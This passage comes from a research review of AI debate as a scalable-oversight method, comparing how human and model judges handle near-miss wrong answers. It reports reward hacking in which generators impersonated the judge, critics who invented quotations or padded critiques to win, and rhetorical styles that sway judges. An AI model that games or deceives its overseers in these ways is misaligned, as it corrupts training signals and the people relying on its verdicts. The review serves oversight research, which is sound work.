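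More persuasive debaters made this judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy. In a tournament of 20 AI debaters, each was more persuasive when defending the correct answer than the wrong one, and the gap was wider for stronger debaters. This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about stories. But these results are averages, which can hide cases where the wrong answer was close to the right one and the debater defending it had the advantage.

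### Why judges still picked the wrong answer

Both teams reviewed the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A mistake could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Khan and colleagues (AI debaters) | *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (human debaters) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct debater used the evidence badly | 67% | 46% |
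| Correct debater did not answer the opponent | 26% | 21% |
| Judge missed something in the debate | 25% | 38% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 5% | 29% |
| Correct answer hard to show with quotations | 26% | Not a category |
| Correct answer only implied by the story | 14% | 4% |
| Question turned on a slight difference in meaning | Not a category | 8% |

In two thirds of the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly. Often the story contained a line that clearly established the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had claimed, but the debater didn't use it. Debaters also commonly repeated an old quotation instead of finding a new one. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, rather than the judges, were limiting accuracy.

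Alice could make the same mistake in the warfarin debate by filling all three rounds with accurate quotations that fit both answers. Careless quoting does less harm when the answers differ in many places, because some of the quotations will still count against the opponent. This error is therefore probably more common on near-misses, but neither team broke down the errors by how close the answers were.

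The 8% in the last row is the closest either study comes to a count of near-misses. The percentages for human debaters are consistent with a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so 8% is about two debates. This isn't enough to calculate an error rate for near-misses, because nobody counted how many of the correctly judged debates also depended on a slight difference in meaning. If ten of the 154 debates did, judges got 20% of them wrong, close to their overall error rate of 16%. If only four did, judges got half of them wrong.

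Close answers also make the answer key less reliable. After each debate in the New York experiment, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it arguable 10% of the time and wrong 3% of the time, even though every untimed QuALITY reader had agreed on it. Khan and colleagues filtered more strictly, keeping only questions that all the untimed readers had marked as unambiguous. Their filter makes judges' errors easier to recognise but, like QuALITY's own, may remove close pairs.

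Few of these distractors seem to have fooled people consistently. When Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling would not have helped on a question where the wrong answer appealed to nearly everyone. The remaining errors come to only one or two of the 47 questions. They leave open whether pooling mainly cancelled out lapses by judges or weak performances by debaters.

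These results depend on having a text to quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. They suggest that debates about physics could use experimental data as evidence instead, but leave open whether their results would carry over to scientific debates that draw on published literature.

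### Wrong answers that follow from a misconception

Carro and colleagues chose topics closer to science and gave the judge no text to check the debaters' claims against. They wrote 100 questions about ten developments that the public may not know much about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second. Each participant first said which of two general statements was true, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

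The study collected 507 human judgments across five versions of the experiment, some of which used panels of judges, but the main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy version, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The individual changes of mind are evidence that the debate group, which started well below chance, did not simply drift back towards 50%. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. If people had just been guessing again, they would have switched at similar rates in both directions.

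Even so, the final accuracy is low, at 57.6%. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the range includes 50%. Debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy is also within the margin of error for groups of this size. The data support the claim that debate corrected more people than it misled, but they don't show that people could judge these questions reliably after reading a debate.

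Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. The debate group's average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

The study's questions limit what it can show about near-misses. Carro and colleagues wrote each wrong statement to follow from a false general belief, as these examples show.

| Correct statement | Wrong statement | False belief behind it |
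|---|---|---|
| In 2022, Frontier became the first public exascale computer | In 2022, Frontier became the first public petascale computer | Nobody has built an exascale computer yet |
| The Joint European Torus released a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy | The Joint European Torus could not produce any plasma | Nobody has achieved controlled fusion |
| A US Army project with the University of Hawai'i uses 3D bioprinting to treat injured soldiers | The Army and the university are using 3D printing to make more military equipment | Nobody has 3D-printed a human organ |
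| Jacob Hanna studies embryo models grown from stem cells | Jacob Hanna studies genetic disorders in early embryos | Such embryo models are impossible |

The two statements about Frontier differ by one word, but they are not a proper near-miss because the experimenters told debaters to argue in line with the general beliefs. The debater defending "petascale" therefore also had to maintain that exascale computers do not exist. A judge who learns that they do exist can reject the answer without knowing anything about Frontier. In a proper near-miss, the wrong answer would correctly identify Frontier as the first public exascale computer but give, say, the wrong year.

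Carro and colleagues used this rule because their debaters were models trained to be truthful, and without it the two sides might have drifted towards the same position in different words. This problem will be worse when testing near-misses with such models, because the positions start out so close.

The judges' first answers confirm how much their general beliefs mattered. Before the debate, judges with the true general belief were right about the specific question 62% of the time, and those with the false one only 20% of the time. After the debate, accuracy rose to 70% in the first group and 44% in the second. The second group gained more, but neither change was significant on its own after correction.

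This debate format can leave factual discrepancies unexamined. In one sample debate, the correct statement is that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s constrained an existing market. In the first round, the debater defending it dates the ban to 1973 and the start of Concorde's commercial service to 1976. By those dates, Concorde was not yet in commercial service when the ban began. The opponent does not use this gap against the argument and instead maintains, as its assigned belief requires, that nobody had built a workable supersonic airliner. If the wrong answer were closer to the right one, the whole debate could be about a discrepancy like this. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them, which would then be a more serious weakness.

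In another version of the experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it, and the second score was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores in the two versions as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the confidence interval for the difference between those scores runs from −15 to +13 percentage points. Debates about near-misses would also help less with other questions. Someone who learns that exascale computers exist can use that to answer other questions about them, whereas knowing which enzyme warfarin blocks helps with few other questions.

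### Language models judging the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. With no instructions about what to believe, most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
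| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these judges lacked little information. Gemma's fall to about chance is harder to explain this way. A judge that weak may switch away from a correct answer when it reads a fluent argument for the wrong one.

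The experimenters instructed model judges to hold either the true or the false general belief, so that some would begin with mistakes. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate seemed to strengthen whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy went from 13% to 8% with the false belief and from 91% to 93% with the true belief, though neither change was significant. Consultancy raised its accuracy with the false belief from 11% to 21% and lowered its accuracy with the true belief from 92% to 75%. Other models behaved differently. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief improved from 4% to 20% after debate.

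These results are hard to interpret because the model had instructions both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stays wrong may be following the first instruction, in which case its answer is a poor measure of how well it weighs evidence.

### Claims that a general outlook does not settle

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also sorted judges by their beliefs, but used questions where those beliefs were a weaker guide to the answer. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims as true or false, and the correct labels were based on scientific journal articles. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued over three rounds that the claim was true, and another argued that it was false. Both had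 access to reference sources, and the judge could question them.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. The ten-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant. It came mostly from judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. For sceptics, the figures were 69% and 64%. The main text reports this smaller difference as not significant (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

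The harm from consultancy came in the 140 sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started out right. About half of these judges gave up the correct answer. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of all consultancy sessions ended with a change from right to wrong, compared with 9% of debate sessions. An opponent who can object seems to help judges keep correct answers as well as fix mistaken ones.

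Before any debate, a judge's general outlook barely predicted whether they would get one of these claims right. Mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%. In this respect the claims resemble near-misses more than the questions in Carro and colleagues' study do. For instance, one claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work could easily answer either way. Evidence that masks block aerosols fits both answers, so the judge needs a comparison between the two kinds of mask.

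If many of the 121 claims are like this one, the gain of seven percentage points is the best available hint of how debate affects people's judgment when a wrong scientific answer is close to the right one. But Rahman and colleagues did not sort the claims by how much evidence the two sides shared, so the gain could have come mainly from claims that one citation settles. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges, so the human results cover a single subject.

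### Judges who defer to the system

In most of these experiments, each answer was equally likely to be correct, so the judge had no reason to trust one side more than the other. But people who use AI systems in practice may know that the system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*. They told people that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and found no overall advantage for the simple oversight protocols they tested. In one of their two studies, showing arguments for both answers did improve accuracy when the model was wrong. In the other, people who researched the question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was incorrect.

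They also suggest that people may do well in such experiments simply by answering when they know and deferring to the model otherwise. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge knows the answer to 30% of the questions, regardless of whether the model gets them right. A judge who follows this strategy will be right 93% of the time. That is better than the 88% in Khan and colleagues' debates, but their judges had no reliable system to defer to, so the figures are not directly comparable.

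The same judge would accept 70% of the model's wrong answers, because those are the ones where the judge knows too little to catch the error. The share would probably be higher for near-misses. Someone who knows roughly how warfarin works can reject a very wrong account of it, but will defer on which enzyme it blocks. Overall accuracy could therefore be high even with a false positive rate close to 100% on near-misses, and an experiment would have to score the model's wrong answers separately to detect this.

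## Experiments with model judges, at test time and in training

Language models are much cheaper judges than people, so researchers can run thousands of debates and change one condition at a time. But searches of arXiv turned up no debate experiment that varies how close the wrong answer is to the right one, and none that reports judges' errors on near-miss science questions separately. Carro and colleagues gave model judges science and technology claims, with mixed results, but the wrong answers in that study followed from broad misconceptions. The evidence on how model judges handle near-misses is therefore indirect and comes from experiments that varied something else.

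### Near-misses built for other tests

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a set of answers with many deliberate near-misses, though nobody debates them. Each of 15 questions has a checklist of ten facts that a complete answer would contain. Each fact has a distractor written to make a closely related claim or repeat a common misconception about the same point. The experimenters build each answer by including some of the ten facts at random and replacing each missing one with its distractor 65% of the time. A model then decides, fact by fact, whether the answer contains it. A judge that goes by length or topics covered can't tell a distractor from the fact it replaces.

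The paper sets out only one graded answer in full. The judge correctly rejected the only distractor and made one mistake in ten verdicts, crediting the answer with an expansion valve when it mentions expansion but not a valve. One example can't give an error rate, but it suggests that a near-miss could also succeed if a debater stays vague about the decisive difference and lets a knowledgeable judge fill in the correct detail.

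Models can also write near-misses. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) prompts a model to write wrong solutions to mathematics problems by making conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic ones, such as reading "4 more than last time" as "last time was 4 more". The model drafts at least three wrong solutions and submits the one it judges most plausible. This selects for plausible solutions, which may not be close to the correct one.

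*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for testing whether models can find errors, is probably the best existing material for expert-level science. It has five collections of long solutions whose errors are known. One collection contains 382 usable solutions to GPQA Diamond questions, some correct and some with flaws that experts inserted. The model being tested classifies a solution as correct or flawed, then identifies the first error. A second model checks whether this matches the error the expert recorded.

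Debate experiments usually measure only the first of these, the verdict. In the warfarin debate, a judge might reject Bob's carboxylase answer because he got the half-life of factor II wrong. The verdict would count as accurate, but the judge would probably accept the same answer from a debater who got the half-life right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues set aside a group of arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify what is wrong with it.

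However, not all of these flawed solutions are near-misses. The dataset focuses on errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong, and one solution may contain several. The models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, differed enough in skill that the weaker ones could judge the stronger ones, but no one has yet run that experiment.

### Judges who see the same question as the debaters

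Kenton and colleagues ran their large comparison in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, took turns as judge. The nine tasks fall into three groups. In the first, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the second, the debaters and the judge saw the same question without a source text, so the debaters' only advantage was that they knew more or reasoned better. The third was a single set of questions with images.

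Debate beat consultancy in all three groups, but how it compared with direct answering depended on the judge and on whether there was a hidden text.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, with a hidden text | Debate against direct answering, with no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
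| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The two middle judges are the most informative about oversight, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Of the two middle judges, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly from debate when there was no hidden text. Even when there was a hidden text, every judge did better when it could read the text itself than when debaters quoted from it.

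When a wrong scientific answer is close to the right one, the dispute usually resembles the tasks in which no text is hidden from the judge. The judge can read the question and both answers, and perhaps the papers too, but doesn't know enough to weigh them. If debate adds little on average on such tasks, there is no strong reason to expect it to add much when the answers are close.

The same experiments also weaken the hope that better debaters will solve the problem. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of defending the correct answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found this advantage for every debater, but on the tasks without a hidden text it didn't clearly grow with the debater's skill.

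The researchers read 12 wrong verdicts by their strongest judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to elicit popular falsehoods. In six of these, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that supported its own answer. Near-misses seem especially open to this tactic. If the question is "What does warfarin block?", Bob can say that "block" includes indirect effects, which would make his answer defensible.

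In another comparison, a model argued for the answer it would have given on its own. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions without a hidden text. Judges in consultancy were about as convinced when the model had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen rightly. With an opponent, they rejected many more of its wrong choices, but also more of its right ones. A model that mistakes a near-miss for the right answer would argue for it in this setup, so an opponent is likely to help there, provided it can see the error.

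GPQA is the most likely source of scientific near-misses, but Kenton and colleagues show its results only as bars in a chart, without numbers, and report no separate test of debate against direct answering on it. With 128 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy would be eight or nine percentage points either way, so a moderate benefit or harm of debate could easily go unnoticed.

They also ran a version of GPQA in which the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the correct answer. They acknowledge that this makes the task much simpler. The honest debater has an authoritative account of why the answer is right, which researchers rarely have for a question that is still open.

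*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports that prompting alone did not make debate work on GPQA with a weaker judge, and that the dataset was too small to fine-tune the judge on.

### When both debaters are wrong

All of these experiments gave the judge one right answer and one wrong answer. In practice, two AI systems may both give wrong answers that are close to the right one. In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako published experiments in which the debaters chose their own positions and the judge could accept both answers or reject both.

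The clearest result comes from programming problems, where automated tests determine whether a solution is correct. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution, and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged them. The judge accepted 30% of the incorrect solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% when each copy also defended its solution without responding to the other, and 90% when the two copies debated each other.

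Most of debate's loss of accuracy came from cases where both solutions were wrong, in which the judge was right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. They also mention preliminary evidence that the judges leaned towards accepting both answers. Accepting both would usually have been right, since both solutions were correct in 82% of cases.

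Suppose one debater says warfarin blocks the carboxylase and the other says it stops the gut from absorbing vitamin K. Both are wrong, and each can refute the other with true statements. A judge who treats every successful refutation as support for the answer of the debater who made it will endorse a wrong answer, and will be more confident the better the refutations are. The option to reject both answers protects against this only if the judge is willing to use it.

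Debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts compared with seeing only the solutions, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Even if every other change was an improvement, debate would still have caused a net loss of about 11 percentage points. Consultancy changed fewer than 5% of verdicts. Across 16 combinations of task, model and format, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, about the same in four and better in one.

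The debates also exposed faults in the answer key. Of the original benchmark's 1,140 problems, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. After repairs, judges' measured accuracy rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. A set of near-miss questions would need at least as much checking.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Three months later, the same researchers and a co-author reported a more encouraging result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), using harder problems, newer models and a different format. A proposer solves the problem, a critic says whether it agrees with the answer, and both can win. The judge then decides whether the proposer's answer is correct. In the comparison protocol, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

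The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer, so the critic could only help the judge check the answer.

They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each class of answers (correct and incorrect), F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, with recall, the share of the class that the judge identifies:

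F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of answers are correct and a judge accepts everything, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only about 41%, because its F1 score for incorrect answers is zero. Macro-F1 is therefore the better measure when the concern is that a judge agrees too easily.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Judge checked the answer itself: consultancy / debate |
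|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

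The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because that prompt helped the judge do better even without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat the 7.3-point gain as the safer estimate. In the three pairs that gained, debate cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without making judges reject many more correct answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

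In the three pairs that improved, but not in the two that gained nothing, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. The debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pair, but this wasn't enough, because a judge already as good as the critic gains nothing from its verdict. In the three successful pairs, judges that saw the critic's message scored within three points of the critic.

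A critic that is much better than the judge at catching wrong answers on average may be no better on near-misses. Suppose that 80% of wrong answers contain gross errors, of which the critic catches 95% and the judge alone catches 80%. The rest are near-misses, of which each catches 40%. The critic catches 12 percentage points more wrong answers overall, so debate should help, but not on near-misses. The critic's advantage could instead be mainly on near-misses if it has a decisive fact that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues did not sort errors by size, so their results don't show which pattern is more common.

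They did find that most of the critics' errors were endorsements of bad answers, rather than invented objections to good ones. A critic seems most likely to endorse a wrong answer by mistake when it is close to the right one. The judge would then see two competent models agree on the wrong enzyme, and neither would have mentioned epoxide. If the experimenter assigns the models opposing sides, they at least argue about the difference that decides the question.

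For the last column of the table, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the successful pairs nearly always had, but the gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the consultancies and only 31% of the debates. After a critic had spoken, this judge tended to summarise the disagreement as if weighing two witnesses' testimony, instead of checking whether the objection was true.

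Summarising may be good enough when one side's account has many flaws, but it seems a poor way to judge a near-miss, where both accounts are fluent and largely true. In the code and puzzle tasks, the judge could run through a counterexample or compare a rule with the grid. For the epoxide measurement, even a judge inclined to check claims would have to rely on testimony unless the protocol gave it a source. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their result carries over to subjects without automatic checks.

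Five pairs are also too few to establish the explanation. The critic's lead and the judge's checking were both present in three pairs and both missing in two, so the data can't separate their effects. *When does debate help a weak judge?* later summarised the pattern as a capability threshold for the judge. Any such threshold can't be the judge's own score on the task, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and gained a great deal, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. General ability could still be the cause, because the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems.

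### How a small bias becomes a reward

Because verdicts serve as rewards in training, a judge's slight preference for near-misses can come to determine which answer the system gives. A simplified model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a system facing a certain kind of question gives either the correct answer or a near-miss, and that each training update changes the odds between them in proportion to the exponential of the difference in average reward. Then

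odds of the near-miss after n updates = starting odds × e^(η × n × d),

where η is the size of each update and d is the near-miss's average reward minus the correct answer's. Earlier, a judge with one modest discriminating fact and a small salience term picked the correct answer 45% of the time and the near-miss 55%, which makes d equal to 0.1. With η set to 1, a system that begins by giving the near-miss 1% of the time will give it about 60% of the time after 50 updates and more than 99% of the time after 100.

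If the judge favoured the correct answer 55% of the time, the same equation would drive the near-miss towards zero, even though the judge would be wrong the other 45%. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help when the judge leans towards the near-miss, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

Real training is more complicated, because the system's answers to one kind of question affect its answers to others. In debate, d can also change. If the opponent learns to bring up the one fact that separates the answers, and the judge learns enough from it, the near-miss is no longer rewarded. But the same judge also rewards the opponent, so the opponent may find something more persuasive to say than that fact.

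### Training a critic along with the solver

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit errors in those verdicts instead of getting better at the task. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

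They compared three formats.

- One turn: a generator writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- Two turns: a critic then argues that the solution is wrong before the judge decides.
- Three turns: the generator also replies to the critic.

One model learned to be both the generator and the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the generator's reward r was the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward was 1 − r, so it gained from every vote against the generator, whether or not the solution was right. Only the experimenters could see the true answers, which they used to measure how reliable the judge remained.

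Their measure of reliability was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, TN the number of wrong ones it rejected, FP the number of wrong ones it accepted, and FN the number of correct ones it rejected. A value of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

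In the one-turn format, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's reliability and the generator's accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's solutions from late in training contained no impersonating comments.

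| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, one turn | 72.6% |
| Judge, two turns | 74.7% |
| Automatic answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the one-turn judge and the answer checker. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy didn't collapse with further training. A method that peaks and then declines is dangerous because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

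Slower learning could account for part of the difference. The experimenters trained the debaters with a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the game stable, and used only half of each batch to improve the generator's solutions. A slower learner should take longer to discover how to fool the judge. But when the experimenters matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of training, so the debaters were probably not just approaching the same collapse more slowly.

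To test a weaker judge, they switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The generator then learned to exploit the judge faster. The judge's reliability held up best with three turns and worst with one. With three turns, the generator came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and two turns. Preliminary experiments with the normal judge had found no benefit from a third turn.

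The transcripts from the weaker judge are less reassuring than the scores. The critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and in two-turn debates the judge was easily swayed. In three-turn debates the generator replied with capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, so the reply seems to have helped despite its style.

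Many of the wrong solutions were probably near-misses, with one faulty step in an otherwise sound derivation. The study doesn't sort them this way, but two of its side results are relevant to close answers. In one, the judge compared two solutions side by side, without a critic. The generator learned to exploit this format even faster than the one-turn format, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Such preferences can more easily decide the outcome when both solutions are mostly right.

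When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked, it produced long critiques, exploited the judge's preference for length and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they acknowledge that such limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. In a similar experiment that they discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

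Spotting an error was also easier to learn than convincing the judge of it. In a separate test, the experimenters kept the generator's solutions fixed and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but it made slow progress when trained to persuade the judge of the true verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its feedback was too noisy. An honest debater facing a near-miss could likewise identify exactly which enzyme is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge.

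## How prominence and fluency shift verdicts

A correct objection can fail because the judge answers a different question from the one in dispute. Someone without training in pharmacology will find it hard to judge which enzyme warfarin blocks. Once the debaters have explained the vitamin K cycle, it is easier to judge which enzyme has more to do with clotting. That is the carboxylase, since it activates the clotting factors. A judge who answers this easier question instead will side with Bob, probably without noticing the switch.

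### Answering an easier question

Psychologists call this attribute substitution, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). Someone who has to judge one property instead judges another that comes to mind more easily, and gives the result as the answer to the original question. Kahneman and Frederick thought this happens when the first property is hard to assess, a related one is easy to assess, and the person's more critical thinking doesn't reject the substitution. The warfarin judge's case meets the first two conditions. An opponent could prompt the judge to reject the substitution by pointing out that an enzyme can be essential to clotting without being the one the drug binds.

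In a well-known survey by Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), students rated their happiness and said how often they had been on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was about 0.66 when the dating question came first, as if students were using their love lives to judge their lives as a whole. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) pooled studies of this kind of order effect and found that it was usually much weaker, so the 1988 result probably exaggerates how much people judge their whole lives by whatever they were just asked about.

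The easier property may simply be processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a piece of information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to call the legible ones true. Unkelbach (2007) later reversed this kind of effect by first training people on statements where ease correlated with falsehood. People therefore seem to learn whether ease usually indicates truth, and in daily life it may well be a fair guide.

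Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that a hard-to-read font made people answer trick questions more carefully, but Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies, including the original, and found no benefit. Making a debate harder to read is therefore unlikely to make its judge more careful.

In the warfarin debate, fluency would favour Bob's more direct answer. But none of these psychologists studied debates, where an opponent has a reason to challenge the easy answer.

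### Debates where one side has a persuasive style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) reports a study in which 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the experimenters gave one side a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment: wordiness, technical-sounding language, fallacious reasoning, or repeated reference to the opening facts. Either side could get the style, so it helped the case against the real culprit as often as it hurt it.

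On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the altered style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant alone, because only about 75 people judged each style. The largest estimate was for wordiness, but the wordy speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so that estimate doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

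The raw figures are less even than the average suggests.

| Debate | Judges | Share who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side altered | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker altered | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two rows. Compared with the unaltered debates, the style had no visible benefit for the first speaker, while the second speaker's share rose from about 29% to 50%. This raises some doubt about the assumption in the experimenters' statistical model that both speakers benefit equally (in log-odds). However, the comparison for the first speaker is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of several points, so it can't settle the question.

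The experimenters also tested each debate on six language models and kept it only if the style moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. Because of this selection, the result doesn't measure the effect of wordiness or jargon in general. It may be a better guide to training, where a system rewarded for winning would also select for styles that sway the judge.

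A more serious limit is that the opponent never responded to the altered speeches. The experimenters rewrote only one side's arguments and rebuttals. The judge still heard both sides, but the opponent's rebuttal addressed the original speech, which was plainer than the one the judge had just read. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of the style when the opponent doesn't challenge it.

The published figures imply that judges who read unaltered debates found the culprit about 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Judges who felt very sure were right less than half the time. The wrong answers were unusually tempting because, in each case, the experimenters picked the innocent suspect whom readers on a mystery website had most suspected. It's hard to say whether debate helped at all, since nobody judged the cases without one.

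The necklace story shows what attribute substitution might look like in a debate. Heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained their choice, 29 of the 34 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those who were wrong reasoned from the pockets, which show only that the colonel could have hidden the necklace. They may have answered the easier question of who could have done it instead of who did it. In another story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

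*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* also reports that judges were 63% accurate when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% accurate otherwise. This could be a large effect of prominence, but there were only four stories, and each had the same speaking order in every version. The two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may just have been easier.

Warning judges about rhetoric seems unlikely to fix the problem. About 30% of judges who read an altered debate could say afterwards which side had the suspect style. They chose that side less often than other judges did (48% vs. 63%) but were no more accurate (52% vs. 51%). The style was on the correct side half the time, so judges who distrusted it rejected right answers as well as wrong ones.

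### An explanation lowers the bar for acceptance

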